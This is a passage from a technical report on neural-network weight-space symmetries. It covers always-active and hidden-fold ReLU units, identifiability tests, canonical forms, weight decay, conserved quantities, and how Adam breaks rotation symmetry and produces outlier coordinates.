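such a pair acts as one linear unit and one ReLU unit. If v₁ + v₂ = 0, only the linear part remains. In a network with one output, a pair like this can compute any linear function of the input, so it can absorb the remainder from any other unit that changes sides. One linear pair is therefore enough to make the orientation of every other unit arbitrary. The same results hold for leaky ReLU, where σ(z) − σ(−z) is also a multiple of z.

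### Always-active units

A ReLU leaves nonnegative numbers unchanged. So in the second hidden layer or later, a unit whose incoming weights and bias are all nonnegative acts as a linear unit, and several such units together act as a small linear layer inside the ReLU layer.

Suppose the first layer computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂), and the second layer has the units

a₁ = ReLU(2h₁ + h₂ + 1) and a₂ = ReLU(h₁ + 2h₂ + 1),

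with outgoing weights 1 and −1. Both units are always active, so the output is a₁ − a₂ = h₁ − h₂.

Now mix them with the matrix M that has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The first unit becomes ReLU(3h₁ + 3h₂ + 2), the second stays the same, and multiplying the outgoing weights by M⁻¹ turns them into 1 and −2. The output is

(3h₁ + 3h₂ + 2) − 2(h₁ + 2h₂ + 1) = h₁ − h₂,

as before. M is not a permutation times a positive diagonal matrix, so an ordinary ReLU layer would not allow it.

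Always-active units don't allow all of GL(n), because some matrices would switch a unit off. For example, if M has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), the first unit becomes ReLU(h₁ − h₂) and the outgoing weights become 1 and 0. For h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1, the output is then 0 instead of −1. If the units' incoming weights and biases are all strictly positive, they allow every invertible matrix close enough to the identity, because the mixed weights and biases stay positive.

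Their biases are also free. Raising the bias of a₁ by 5 and lowering the output bias by 5 leaves the output unchanged, because nothing in the network depends on where a₁ is zero.

### No removable unit, but continuous freedom

Neither second-layer unit in the example can be removed. With only one of them, the output would be a constant plus v·ReLU(…), which is bounded on one side, whereas h₁ − h₂ can be arbitrarily large in both directions. Petzka and colleagues use a similar argument about signs to show that one ReLU unit cannot always replace two always-active ones. A first-layer unit cannot be removed either, because the output would then depend on only one linear combination of x₁ and x₂.

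So a network can be as small as possible and still have a continuous range of equivalent weights that rescaling does not explain. Small changes to the weights preserve this freedom, because positive weights stay positive, but most small changes destroy the sign reversal that turns A into B.

Grillo and Montúfar use always-active units to construct their open sets of such weights. The construction requires at least two hidden layers, at least two units in every layer, including the input and output, and at least four units in the last hidden layer. They first build earlier layers that the function determines, then place two always-active units alongside units with visible folds in the last hidden layer. Mixing the two always-active units gives four degrees of freedom, two from positive rescaling and two that are new.

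Pruning a deep ReLU network to its minimum size therefore does not guarantee that its weights are identifiable, although it does for tanh networks with one hidden layer.

### Folds that a later layer hides

A first-layer fold leaves no trace in the output if every second-layer unit is off along it. Take the first-layer units h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂), and let the only second-layer unit be

ReLU(h₁ − h₂ − 1).

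This second-layer unit is on only where x₁ is greater than 1, but h₁ switches on at x₁ = 0. Changing h₁ to ReLU(x₁ + t) and the second bias from −1 to −1 − t leaves the second-layer unit's output the same for any t ≥ −1, because the two changes cancel where that unit is on and it stays off elsewhere. The first unit switches on at x₁ = ½ when t = −½, and at x₁ = −5 when t = 5. The function determines only that this switching point is no higher than 1.

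Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, give a general condition under which the second layer hides the fold of first-layer unit j. Every second-layer unit must have a positive weight from j, no positive weight from any other first-layer unit, and no positive bias. Only unit j can then switch the second layer on, and it must already be past its own fold to do so.

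If the second layer has only one unit, the direction of the hidden fold can change too. In the example, replacing h₁ with ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ with ReLU(−x₂), with the second layer unchanged, gives the same function for every input, although the first hidden unit now depends on x₁ − x₂ instead of x₁. For the input (3, 1), the second-layer unit receives 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 before the change and 2 − 0 − 1 = 1 after it. For (3, −1), it receives 3 − 0 − 1 = 2 before and 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 after.

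With two or more second-layer units, the hidden fold's direction is fixed for generic weights, because each of these units makes a visible fold parallel to it in the region where only unit j is on in the first layer.

For non-generic weights, even the layer that a fold belongs to can be ambiguous. Grillo and Montúfar give a function of two inputs whose folds are three rays meeting at a point. For each ray, they find a network in which that ray comes from the first layer and the other two come from the second.

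### A complete test for two hidden layers

Gegenfurtner and colleagues found all the generic weight settings that compute a given function for one class of networks. These "three-layer" networks have two hidden ReLU layers and a linear output layer, and the first hidden layer is no wider than the input. "Generic" means, as in Grillo and Montúfar's theorem, that folds meet only in the expected ways and products of weight matrices have the highest possible rank.

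With at least two units in the first hidden layer, a generic setting has freedom beyond order and scale exactly when the second layer's incoming weights and biases show one of these sign patterns:

- Some unit's incoming weights and bias are all negative, so it is dead.
- Some unit's incoming weights and bias are all positive, so it is always active.
- All second-layer units have a positive weight from the same first-layer unit, and all their other weights and biases are negative, so they hide a fold.

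Checking a network for extra freedom takes one pass over the signs of the second layer's weights. The sizes of the weights don't matter, and neither does anything in the first or last layer.

The paper also describes which equivalent settings exist. If the network has no dead units and no hidden folds, the function determines the first layer up to the order and scale of its units. Because this layer is no wider than the input, its outputs cover every nonnegative vector, so any equivalent second layer must match the original on all of them. Each second-layer unit with a fold keeps that fold and its change of slope, but may be able to switch which side of the fold it is active on. The always-active units must then supply any remaining linear function.

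How many units can change sides depends on the number of always-active units. In a network with one output:

- With no always-active unit, no unit can change sides.
- With one, a set of units can change sides only if the coefficients of the leftover linear function all have the same sign, because a single always-active unit cannot produce mixed signs.
- With two, every unit with a fold can change sides, because any linear function is the difference of two with nonnegative coefficients.

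For example, add the unit ReLU(h₁ − h₂ + 1), with outgoing weight 1, to the always-active pair a₁ and a₂ from before. The output is

ReLU(h₁ − h₂ + 1) + a₁ − a₂ = ReLU(h₂ − h₁ − 1) + 2a₁ − 2a₂ + 1.

The new unit is active on the opposite side of its fold, and changes to the always-active pair and the output bias compensate for the difference. In networks with one hidden layer, this reversal required an exact relation among the weights or two units with the same fold. Here it is possible for an open set of weights.

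The description gives an algorithm for deciding whether two generic settings compute the same function. The algorithm checks whether one setting belongs to the family described for the other, and it runs in time polynomial in the size of the network. Comparing outputs on a sample of inputs cannot prove that the functions are equal.

Gegenfurtner and colleagues expect the problem to become much harder outside this class. If the first hidden layer is wider than the input, its outputs form a patchwork of flat pieces instead of filling the nonnegative region, and the number of activation patterns to consider may grow exponentially.

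### Pairs of layers can pass when the whole network fails

In deep networks with polynomial activation functions, checking consecutive pairs of layers can establish identifiability. Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that this check is not enough for ReLU networks. They consider networks with three hidden layers, where neither of the first two is wider than the layer before it. For all such widths, there are weights for which layers 1 and 2 are identifiable together, and so are layers 2 and 3, but all three together are not.

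A small example shows how this can happen. Let h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂) again, and let the second and third layers compute

g₁ = ReLU(3h₁ + 2h₂ − 1), g₂ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 2), and ReLU(g₁ − g₂ + ½).

Each pair of layers, followed by a linear output layer, passes the sign test. The second layer's rows of weights and biases are (3, 2, −1) and (1, 1, −2), and the third layer's row is (1, −1, ½). Each row has both positive and negative entries, and neither layer hides a fold.

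In the whole network, however, h₁ and h₂ are never negative, so 3h₁ + 2h₂ − 1 is always greater than h₁ + h₂ − 2, and g₁ is never less than g₂. The third-layer unit's input is therefore always at least ½, and the unit never switches off, so one can raise its bias and lower the output bias to match. Testing layers 2 and 3 on their own does not reveal this freedom because it allows negative values of h₁, for which g₂ can exceed g₁.

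Proving that a unit deep in a network is always active requires finding the smallest input it can receive, given what all the earlier layers do.

### A numerical test for continuous freedom

For deeper networks, the practical alternative is to estimate the functional dimension at the network's own weights, by computing the rank of the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights and biases for many inputs. If the rank is lower than the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units, the network may have continuous freedom beyond rescaling. The directions in weight space that the matrix maps to zero show which weights to examine.

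The network with output a₁ − a₂ has 15 weights and biases and 4 hidden units, so the full value of the rank would be 15 − 4 = 11. But after any small change to the weights, the function still has only two folds, plus a constant. Each fold takes three numbers to describe and the constant takes one, so the rank is at most 7. Two of the four missing dimensions come from mixing the always-active units, and the other two come from shifting their biases.

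Since the rank reveals only nearby alternatives, network A passes this test even though B computes the same function with different units.

Grigsby and colleagues applied this test to random networks with one output. They drew the weights from normal distributions with the usual variance for ReLU networks and gave the biases a variance of 0.01. They drew the inputs from a standard normal distribution, using 100 times as many inputs as the highest possible rank. For each architecture, they drew 5,000 networks, with the input dimension equal to the width of the hidden layers. The table shows how many had full functional dimension.

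| | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 4 (three hidden layers) | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| Depth 6 (five hidden layers) | 1% | 3% | 5% |

These percentages are lower bounds. A weight that matters only in a region that none of the sampled inputs reached would count as free.

Gegenfurtner and colleagues' sign patterns allow an exact calculation for two hidden layers. Suppose both layers have width n and all signs are independent and equally likely. Each second-layer unit has n weights and one bias, so the probability that their signs are not all the same is 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. This holds for all n units with probability (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)ⁿ. Subtracting the tiny probability of a hidden fold gives 85% for width 5, 99.0% for width 10 and 99.95% for width 15. With one more hidden layer, these figures drop to 25%, 48% and 66%. This suggests that depth matters a great deal, though some of the drop may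 come from the limited sample of inputs.

Grigsby and colleagues suggest that depth makes the activity of individual units more variable, so more units are dead and more of the earlier folds disappear. When the width and input dimension grow together, the folds of neighbouring layers are more likely to cross, and these crossings reveal the weights. When they kept the input dimension at 5 and widened only the hidden layers, the share of networks with full dimension fell slightly.

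In some architectures, the measured dimensions clustered at values roughly one layer width apart. The paper leaves this spacing unexplained, since by its count a dead unit should lower the dimension by twice the width, and a pair of units that are never on together should lower it by 1. But dead units in the last hidden layer would fit. In a network with a single output, such a unit has n incoming weights, a bias and one outgoing weight. Rescaling already accounts for one of these n + 2 numbers, so the dead unit lowers the dimension by n + 1.

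The low percentages are consistent with the existence theorems, which guarantee only an open set of identifiable weights. A share of 1%, or even one in a million, would satisfy the theorems, so they give no reason to assume that a given deep network has identifiable weights.

Random networks may also differ from trained ones. Petzka and colleagues trained a simple network on handwritten digits and consistently found that about half of each unit's incoming weights were negative. In a wide layer, this practically rules out units with only positive weights, the simplest kind of always-active unit. But a unit can also be always active despite a negative weight, like the third-layer one above.

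### A catalogue, and its effect on hidden activity

Theiss and colleagues (September 2026) catalogue the known symmetries of networks with one hidden layer and examine what each one does to the hidden units' activity. They call the list of values a unit takes over a set of inputs a feature. Every symmetry in the catalogue combines adding, duplicating, and scaling features, or reverses these operations.

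| Symmetry | Units involved | Effect on the features |
|---|---|---|
| Positive rescaling or sign flip | One unit | Scaling |
| Duplicate group | Copies of one unit that share out its outgoing weights | Duplication |
| Zero group | Units with equal incoming weights and biases, whose outgoing weights add up to zero | Addition, then duplication if there are several |
| Constant unit | A unit with no incoming weights, only a bias | Addition |
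| Linear group (for ReLU or GELU) | Units on both sides of one fold, whose outgoing weights add up to zero | Addition of two opposite features, with duplication if needed |
| Linear duplicate group (for ReLU or GELU) | Units on both sides of one fold that together replace one unit | Addition of the opposite feature, with duplication if needed |

Tanh and sigmoid have counterparts of the last two, which leave a constant remainder instead of a linear one.

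A linear group adds a linear term to the output, so it preserves the function only in combination with other groups that cancel that term. For example, adding B − A to network A leaves the output unchanged because B − A consists of three linear groups whose linear terms cancel. Each original unit of A then has a copy with the opposite outgoing weight. Each such pair is a zero group, and removing all three pairs leaves network B.

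The catalogue also shows which features persist. For tanh and Gaussian units, and for activation functions such as ELU that relate σ(z) and σ(−z) in neither of these ways, every feature of the smallest network also appears, up to scale, in every larger network that the catalogue's symmetries can produce from it. For ReLU, only the fold has to persist, so every visible fold needs at least one unit, which can be on either side.

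This matters for comparisons of hidden layers. Networks A and B have no spare units and give the same output for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), but their hidden layers represent these inputs differently. In A, the hidden vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with a cosine similarity of 0. In B, both are (0, 0, 1), with a cosine similarity of 1.

Spare units widen the range much further. Theiss and colleagues compare a network's matrix of dot products between hidden vectors with a fixed reference matrix, which could come from another network or from brain recordings, by correlating their off-diagonal entries. Each unit adds a term to the network's matrix. Positive rescaling can give these terms any positive weights, and a zero group can add new terms without changing the network's output.

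For ReLU networks with a fixed function, the range of possible correlations provably grows with width until it reaches a limit that does not depend on the function. If the reference comes from another ReLU network given the same inputs, the upper limit is a correlation of 1, even if that network computes something entirely different. This is because one can add the other network's units as zero groups and scale them up until they dominate the matrix.

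When the inputs are affinely independent (no input is a weighted average of the others, with negative weights allowed), the correlation with any reference whose off-diagonal entries are not all equal can get arbitrarily close to either 1 or −1. Inputs are typically affinely independent when there are no more of them than the input dimension plus one, as with a few hundred images of thousands of pixels each. For P inputs, P(P − 1)/2 − 1 units beyond the minimum are always enough, which is 44 extra units for 10 inputs and 4,949 for 100.

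These statements cover which weights exist, not which ones training finds, and choosing the smallest weights removes much of the range. The range could also be wider than the catalogue implies, since Theiss and colleagues do not claim that their symmetries reach every network with the same function.

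## Removing the remaining freedom by convention or by training

To compare two networks in the same orbit, one can apply a fixed rule that picks one representative, called a canonical form, from each orbit. Training also ends at one point of an orbit, and the penalty on large weights and the optimizer both influence which point.

### Canonical forms for ReLU and tanh layers

Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, asks that a canonical form be the same for all equivalent networks, that it leave only one or a few representatives, and that an algorithm can compute it from the weights. For a ReLU layer without dead or duplicate units, such an algorithm has two steps:

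1. Divide each unit's incoming weights and bias by their joint length, and multiply its outgoing weights by the same number.
2. Sort the units by a fixed key, such as the first incoming weight, and break ties with the second incoming weight, and so on.

For example, suppose two units compute ReLU(2x₂) and ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂), with outgoing weights 3 and 1. Normalizing their incoming weights gives ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂), with outgoing weights 6 and 5. Sorting by the first incoming weight, largest first, then swaps them. Any reordered or rescaled copy of this network ends in the same form. In a deep network, the procedure has to start with the first layer, because the factors moved out of one layer change the incoming weights of the next.

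Tanh units have a free sign but no free scale. Before sorting, one can reverse signs where needed to make each unit's first nonzero incoming weight positive. For example, −tanh(−2x₁ + x₂) becomes tanh(2x₁ − x₂). For an irreducible network with one hidden layer of n units, reversing signs and then sorting picks one of the 2ⁿ·n! equivalent settings.

Zhao and colleagues describe a use for such rules in Bayesian neural networks, where training produces a large sample of weight settings instead of a single one. Without a canonical form, much of the variation in the sample may come from relabelling.

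### Ties and negligible units

If two units tie on every incoming weight and on the bias, they are duplicates, and one has to merge them first.

Near-ties are harder to handle. If two units have first incoming weights of 0.500 and 0.501, a tiny change to either can swap their places, and comparing the two sorted lists then pairs each unit with the wrong one. Kutomanov considers this instability the main drawback of existing ordering methods and instead characterizes each unit by the sample inputs that activate it.

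Any rule that sorts the units by a key must change their order abruptly at some weights. Suppose two units have incoming weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0), no biases, and equal outgoing weights. If both weight vectors rotate together through 180 degrees, they never coincide, and they end in each other's starting positions. The network is then a reordered copy of the original, so it must have the same canonical form. But if the order had never jumped, the unit listed first would still be first, now with incoming weights (−1, 0) instead of (1, 0), and the canonical form would be different.

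Normalizing also exaggerates the differences between units with very small incoming weights. Incoming weights of (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001) are almost the same, but they become perpendicular after division by their lengths. A unit whose incoming weights and bias are all zero can't be normalized at all. The canonical form would also include units with outgoing weights of zero, which have no effect on the output. One remedy is to sort units by the length of their outgoing weights after normalization, which puts negligible units last, and to ignore those below a threshold. This misses units that have large weights but nearly cancel one another.

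### Linear layers

For two matrices with no nonlinearity between them, a canonical form comes from the singular value decomposition of their product,

W₂W₁ = USVᵀ.

The columns of U and V are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and S is a diagonal matrix of singular values, largest first. Setting W₁ = √S·Vᵀ and W₂ = U√S gives one hidden unit for each nonzero singular value, and any spare units get zero weights. In the earlier example with output 3x₁ + x₂, unit 1 gets incoming weights (1.69, 0.56) and outgoing weight 1.78, and all of unit 2's weights are zero.

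If the nonzero singular values all differ, only signs remain free, because one can reverse a column of U together with the matching column of V. A sign rule like the one for tanh fixes them. If two singular values are equal, the decomposition is ambiguous even after the signs are fixed. For example, the 2×2 identity matrix equals RRᵀ for every rotation R, so any perpendicular pair of hidden axes works equally well.

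Nearly equal singular values make the axes unstable. The matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 0.99) has singular directions along the coordinate axes. The matrix with rows (1, 0.01) and (0.01, 1) has the same singular values, 1.01 and 0.99, but its singular directions lie at 45 degrees, even though each entry differs by only 0.01. When the other singular values are well separated from such a pair, the plane that the two directions span is stable, so one can still compare planes.

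A canonical form makes two descriptions comparable, but it does not make its axes meaningful, because they can depend on the units of the inputs. Suppose a linear network has the outputs 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂, with x₁ measured in millimetres. Its canonical hidden units compute multiples of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Recording x₁ in centimetres instead divides its values by 10. If the weights are adjusted to keep the outputs the same, the second canonical unit computes a multiple of x₂ − 0.008x₁, where x₁ is still the value in millimetres. This is almost exactly x₂, rather than the difference between the inputs.

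### The smallest weights

Weight decay, a common addition to training, penalizes the sum of the squared weights. Equivalent networks can have very different sums, so the penalty removes some of the freedom.

Let w contain a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias, and let a contain its outgoing weights. Rescaling the unit by α changes its share of the penalty to

α²‖w‖² + ‖a‖²/α².

The derivative with respect to α² is ‖w‖² − ‖a‖²/α⁴, which is zero when α² = ‖a‖/‖w‖. The penalty is then 2‖w‖‖a‖, and the incoming and outgoing weights have the same length. For example, a unit with incoming weights of length 8 and outgoing weights of length 2 has a penalty of 68. The best choice, α = ½, makes both lengths 4 and reduces the penalty to 32.

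Every unit is balanced in this way at any minimum of the training loss plus the penalty, because rescaling an unbalanced unit would lower the penalty without changing the loss. The penalty therefore fixes the scale of each unit but not the order of the units, since reordering them does not change the sum of squares.

In a deep network, a weight between two hidden units is outgoing for one and incoming for the other, so the two units' best scales depend on each other. Zhao and colleagues describe two algorithms that search for the rescaling that minimizes the norm of the weights. Alternating this rescaling with ordinary training steps sped up training and improved test accuracy.

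The penalty can leave spare units in place. For example, two copies of a balanced unit, each with incoming and outgoing weights divided by √2, can replace the original without changing the total output or penalty. Each copy contributes half of the original unit's output and half of its penalty.

For a linear pair, the penalty becomes ‖GW₁‖² + ‖W₂G⁻¹‖², where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. To find its minimum, let G = I + εA for a small ε and an arbitrary matrix A. To first order, the penalty changes by

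2ε·tr(A(W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂)),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. At a minimum this must be zero for every A, which requires W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂.

The canonical form above satisfies this condition, since both sides equal S. So does every rotated or reflected copy,

W₁ = R√S·Vᵀ and W₂ = U√S·Rᵀ.

All of these solutions have the same penalty, twice the sum of the product's singular values. Braun and colleagues prove that, for two-layer linear regression, they are the only solutions with the smallest weights. The penalty therefore reduces the freedom from GL(n) to O(n). For a layer of 512 units with a full-rank product, this reduces the number of dimensions from 262,144 to 130,816.

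In the example with output 3x₁ + x₂, unit 1 can compute the whole output, or a 45-degree rotation can divide the computation equally between the two units. The penalty on squared weights is 6.32 in both versions because rotation doesn't change it. A penalty on absolute values would be 4.03 in the first version and 5.70 in the second, so it would favor the first.

The choice of norm also affects the similarities between hidden vectors. Braun and colleagues compare minimizing the squared weights with minimizing the squared hidden activity plus the squared outgoing weights. Each rule gives a unique similarity matrix HᵀH, but the two matrices generally differ. In the task about items in a hierarchy, the activity-based rule gave similarities that followed the hierarchy, while the smallest weights gave similarities that mixed the hierarchy with the statistics of the inputs. The two rules give the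 same similarities if the inputs are whitened (uncorrelated and with equal variance).

### When the smallest weights fix the geometry of a ReLU layer

Theiss and colleagues ask when choosing the smallest weights in an orbit leaves only one possible HᵀH for a network with one hidden ReLU layer and no output bias. Their answer uses the invariant from the start of the report, here called β. For each fold, β is the sum over its units of the outgoing weights times the length of the vector of incoming weights and bias. A fold appears in the output only if its β is not zero.

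The units at a fold can be active on either side, so a network can divide β between the two sides. The division affects the linear term that the units leave behind. The first condition is that some division, with nonnegative shares and no more units than the layer has, reproduces the function's linear term using only the visible folds. Under this condition, the smallest possible penalty is

2(‖β₁‖ + ‖β₂‖ + …),

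with one term for each visible fold. The zero groups that could push HᵀH towards almost any reference disappear, because they would add to the penalty. Each visible fold contributes to HᵀH with weight ‖β‖, so a fold that matters more to the function also matters more to the geometry.

The division between the two sides may still be free, so Theiss and colleagues add a second condition to rule this out. For each visible fold, they scale the incoming weights and bias of a unit there to length 1 and multiply them by β, which gives a vector, or a matrix if there are several outputs. If these vectors or matrices are linearly independent across folds, only one division works, and all networks with the smallest weights have the same HᵀH, however many further units the layer has.

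The network ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) meets both conditions, since its vectors, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), are independent. All six two-unit XOR networks that Theiss and colleagues analyse also meet them.

Networks A and B from the previous section fail the second condition. Their vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), apart from signs, and the third is the sum of the other two. After balancing, both networks have a penalty of 2(1 + 1 + √2) ≈ 6.83, although A represents the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) as unrelated and B represents them as identical. With six units, any mixture of A and B also has this penalty. Choosing the smallest weights therefore does not determine how the network represents these inputs.

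A network that computes x as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) fails the first condition. The contributions to β at its only fold are 1 and −1, which cancel, so it has no visible folds to supply the linear term.

With one output, independence is possible only if the number of visible folds is at most the number of inputs plus one. But the second condition is sufficient but not necessary. The function ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2) has three folds and only one input, yet only one division works. All three units are active on the right, and moving any share to the left would reduce the slope of the linear term, which nothing else could restore.

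### When training favours no member of an orbit

Without a penalty, the starting weights and the update rule determine where in an orbit training ends. Suppose that, for a symmetry g, the random initialization is as likely to produce gθ as θ, and a training step from gθ leads to g applied to the result of a step from θ. Then g leaves the distribution of the weights unchanged at the start and after every step, so training is as likely to end at gθ as at θ, for any weights θ.

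If a length-preserving linear map g leaves the loss unchanged, so that L(gθ) = L(θ), then ∇L(gθ) = g∇L(θ). Applying g to the weights therefore applies g to each gradient descent step as well. This covers reorderings, sign flips and rotations that leave the loss unchanged. Whether g also preserves the distribution of the initial weights depends on the initialization. Independent zero-mean normal weights with equal variance have a density that depends only on the sum of squares, so rotations do not change it. If the weights are instead drawn independently and uniformly from one interval centred on zero, only reorderings and sign flips preserve their distribution.

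Gradient descent therefore favours no index in a ReLU layer. If unit 37 detects a particular edge in one run, unit 12 is as likely as unit 37 to detect it in another. With Gaussian initialization, gradient descent also favours no direction in a linear hidden layer. Each run still ends at particular weights and axes, so a finding about those axes can be correct for that run without recurring in the next.

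Rescaling meets neither requirement. For example, if a single ReLU unit has input 1, target 2 and loss ½(aw − 2)², a gradient step with learning rate 0.1 from w = a = 1 moves both weights to 1.1 and raises the output from 1 to 1.21. The same step from the equivalent weights w = 10 and a = 0.1 gives w = 10.01 and a = 1.1, which raises the output to 11.01. Zhao and colleagues describe optimizers designed to avoid this. One of them, Path-SGD, measures the size of a step by the change in the products of weights along paths from input to output, which rescaling does not change.

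### Quantities that gradient flow conserves

Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent for infinitely small steps, in which the weights move with velocity −∇L. Since L(cw, a/c) is the same for every positive c, its derivative at c = 1 is zero:

w·∇_w L − a·∇_a L = 0.

Along the flow, ‖w‖² − ‖a‖² changes at −2 times the left-hand side, which is zero, so it stays constant. Each ReLU unit therefore remains as unbalanced throughout training as it was at initialization.

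For a linear pair, let D be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product W₂W₁. The chain rule gives the gradients W₂ᵀD for W₁ and DW₁ᵀ for W₂. With C = W₂ᵀDW₁ᵀ, both W₁W₁ᵀ and W₂ᵀW₂ change at the rate −(C + Cᵀ), so their difference,

W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂,

is constant. This is a symmetric matrix with n(n + 1)/2 independent entries. Zhao and colleagues report a proof that a linear pair has no other independent conserved quantities. GL(n) has n² dimensions, and the n(n − 1)/2 left over correspond to rotations.

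These differences must also be zero when the weights are as small as possible. If the initial weights are tiny, the differences start near zero and stay there, so gradient flow ends close to balance without weight decay. Adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss makes each difference shrink in proportion to e^(−2λt). Neither tiny initial weights nor the penalty determines the rotation R. Actual gradient steps conserve the differences only approximately. In the unbalanced example above, ‖w‖² − ‖a‖² falls from 99.99 to 98.99 in one step.

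Only some continuous symmetries give a conserved quantity. Gegenfurtner and colleagues show that the freedom to mix always-active units gives one locally, but the freedom to move a fold that a later layer hides does not.

### What changes with Adam

Adam squares each coordinate of the gradient separately. Squaring commutes with reordering the coordinates and removes their signs, but it does not commute with other rotations. Unlike gradient descent, Adam can therefore favour directions along the axes of a linear layer over directions between them, though neither method favours a particular axis.

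Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, proves exactly which update rules respect rotations, among those that use only the current gradient. Write the gradient of one factor as a matrix Γ with a column for each hidden coordinate. The rule respects every rotation of the hidden axes if and only if the update has the form

H(ΓΓᵀ)Γ,

where H is any matrix-valued function. A rotation Q turns Γ into ΓQ and leaves ΓΓᵀ the same, so the update turns with it. Gradient descent has this form, with H constant. So does the core step of Muon, a newer optimizer that replaces every nonzero singular value of the update by 1. No fixed nonlinear function of the separate entries has this form.

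Singh tested the difference with pairs of small transformers that started with the same function but had differently rotated query and key matrices. Both members of each pair learned addition modulo 47 from the same data in the same order. Control pairs started with the same axes and differed only by random noise of size 10⁻⁷. With Adam, the rotated pairs differed after one step by four orders of magnitude more than the control pairs. By the end of training, their query-key products, which do not depend on the choice of axes, differed by 56%. With stochastic gradient descent, the rotated pairs differed no more than the controls. So with Adam, the choice among equivalent starting weights can affect both the function a network learns and its final axes.

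Breaking the rotation symmetry is only part of what distinguishes Adam from gradient descent. In another experiment, Singh trained factored models to recover a hidden 40-by-40 matrix of rank 3 from incomplete measurements. Adam's relative error was 0.570, compared with 0.201 for a version with one shared step size for all weights. A third version, which preserved the rotation symmetry but kept separate step sizes for the rows of each factor, had an error of 0.461. Restoring the symmetry closed about 30% of the gap between the first two.

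Adam's dependence on axes extends to the input layer. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer to separate clusters of points in a plane. When the clusters lined up with the coordinate axes, Adam learned a curved boundary close to the best possible one, and gradient descent learned a straight line. After they rotated the data by less than six degrees, Adam also learned a straight line, which was worse than gradient descent's.

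In *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design*, Lau and Su (2026) propose giving each kind of weight matrix an update that commutes with that layer's symmetries. For example, the update for the matrix that turns tokens into vectors should commute with reorderings of the vocabulary and rotations of the vectors. In their language-model experiments, such updates consistently gave a lower validation loss than AdamW.

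### Outlier coordinates in the residual stream

The very large coordinates that Elhage and colleagues found in the residual stream are the best-studied case of training favouring particular axes that the network's function does not determine. They measure alignment with the axes by kurtosis, the average fourth power of the coordinates' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of the variance. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of a hidden vector are roughly normally distributed and have a kurtosis of 3. A single dominant coordinate among D gives a value close to D. In their model, the kurtosis was far above 3, and randomly rotating the same vectors reduced it to almost exactly 3.

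They also trained a model in which every layer read from and wrote to the residual stream through its own fixed random rotation. The outliers almost disappeared, but the model performed as well as the original, so it does not need them. The outliers seem to depend on many layers sharing the same axes.

Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam was the cause but did not train a model without it. Caples and Neuhaus made the comparison in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, using a 12-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The excess kurtosis, measured relative to a normal distribution, was more than 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with stochastic gradient descent and momentum, which took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

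*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared more optimizers on a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. The model's normalization layers used a single learned scale, so they favored no axes. The paper also introduced OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's formula, and rotates the resulting step back.

| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Largest activation | Perplexity |
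|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 432.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (similar to Adam, without averaging past gradients) | 70.5 | 302.2 | 27.4 |
| Gradient descent with momentum, 8 times as many steps | 5.0 | 17.8 | 25.3 |
| Gradient descent without momentum, 8 times as many steps | 3.2 | 13.1 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 43.5 | 26.8 |

OrthoAdam is the most informative comparison because it reaches nearly the same perplexity as Adam and changes only the axes in which Adam's formula applies.

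The optimizer is only part of the explanation. All the models in the table used a modified softmax that lets an attention head ignore every token. With the standard softmax, kurtosis with OrthoAdam was 323. In longer runs of the GPT-2 model with the standard softmax, OrthoAdam reduced kurtosis from 141.5 to 20.2 for most tokens, but only from 514.9 to 446.4 for the first token of each text. In a Llama-style model of similar size with the standard softmax, kurtosis was about 170 with or without OrthoAdam, and only the combination of OrthoAdam and the modified softmax reduced it to 6.9. Softmax acts on attention scores, not on the coordinates of the residual stream, so the symmetry argument does not explain these results.

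The outliers can be removed after training, whatever their cause. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates the weights of trained language models to get equivalent networks without outliers. This makes the numbers easier to store at low precision, and with 4 bits per number, the models kept 99% of their zero-shot accuracy.

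## Matching units between separately trained networks

Weight-space symmetries leave a network's function unchanged. Networks trained from different random initial weights usually compute slightly different functions, so no symmetry maps one exactly onto the other. Canonical forms are of limited use for matching their units, because small differences between two networks can change the order in which the units appear. Researchers instead look for the symmetry that brings one network as close as possible to the other, then measure the remaining difference.

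Most of these comparisons use activity rather than weights. They run both networks on the same inputs and record each unit's activity as a list with one number per input. Li, Yosinski and colleagues used these lists to pair units one to one in *Convergent Learning* (2015). They also looked for single units that correspond to several units in the other network, and for groups that correspond to groups.

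### A three-unit example

A ReLU layer allows reordering and positive rescaling of its units, so a comparison of two ReLU layers should ignore both. Godfrey and colleagues first divide each unit's list of activations by its Euclidean norm, which removes the scale, and then find the one-to-one pairing of units that minimizes the total squared distance between paired lists.

Suppose two networks with three units each, the left network and the right network, produce this activity on three inputs:

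| Unit | Activity | Normalized |
|---|---|---|
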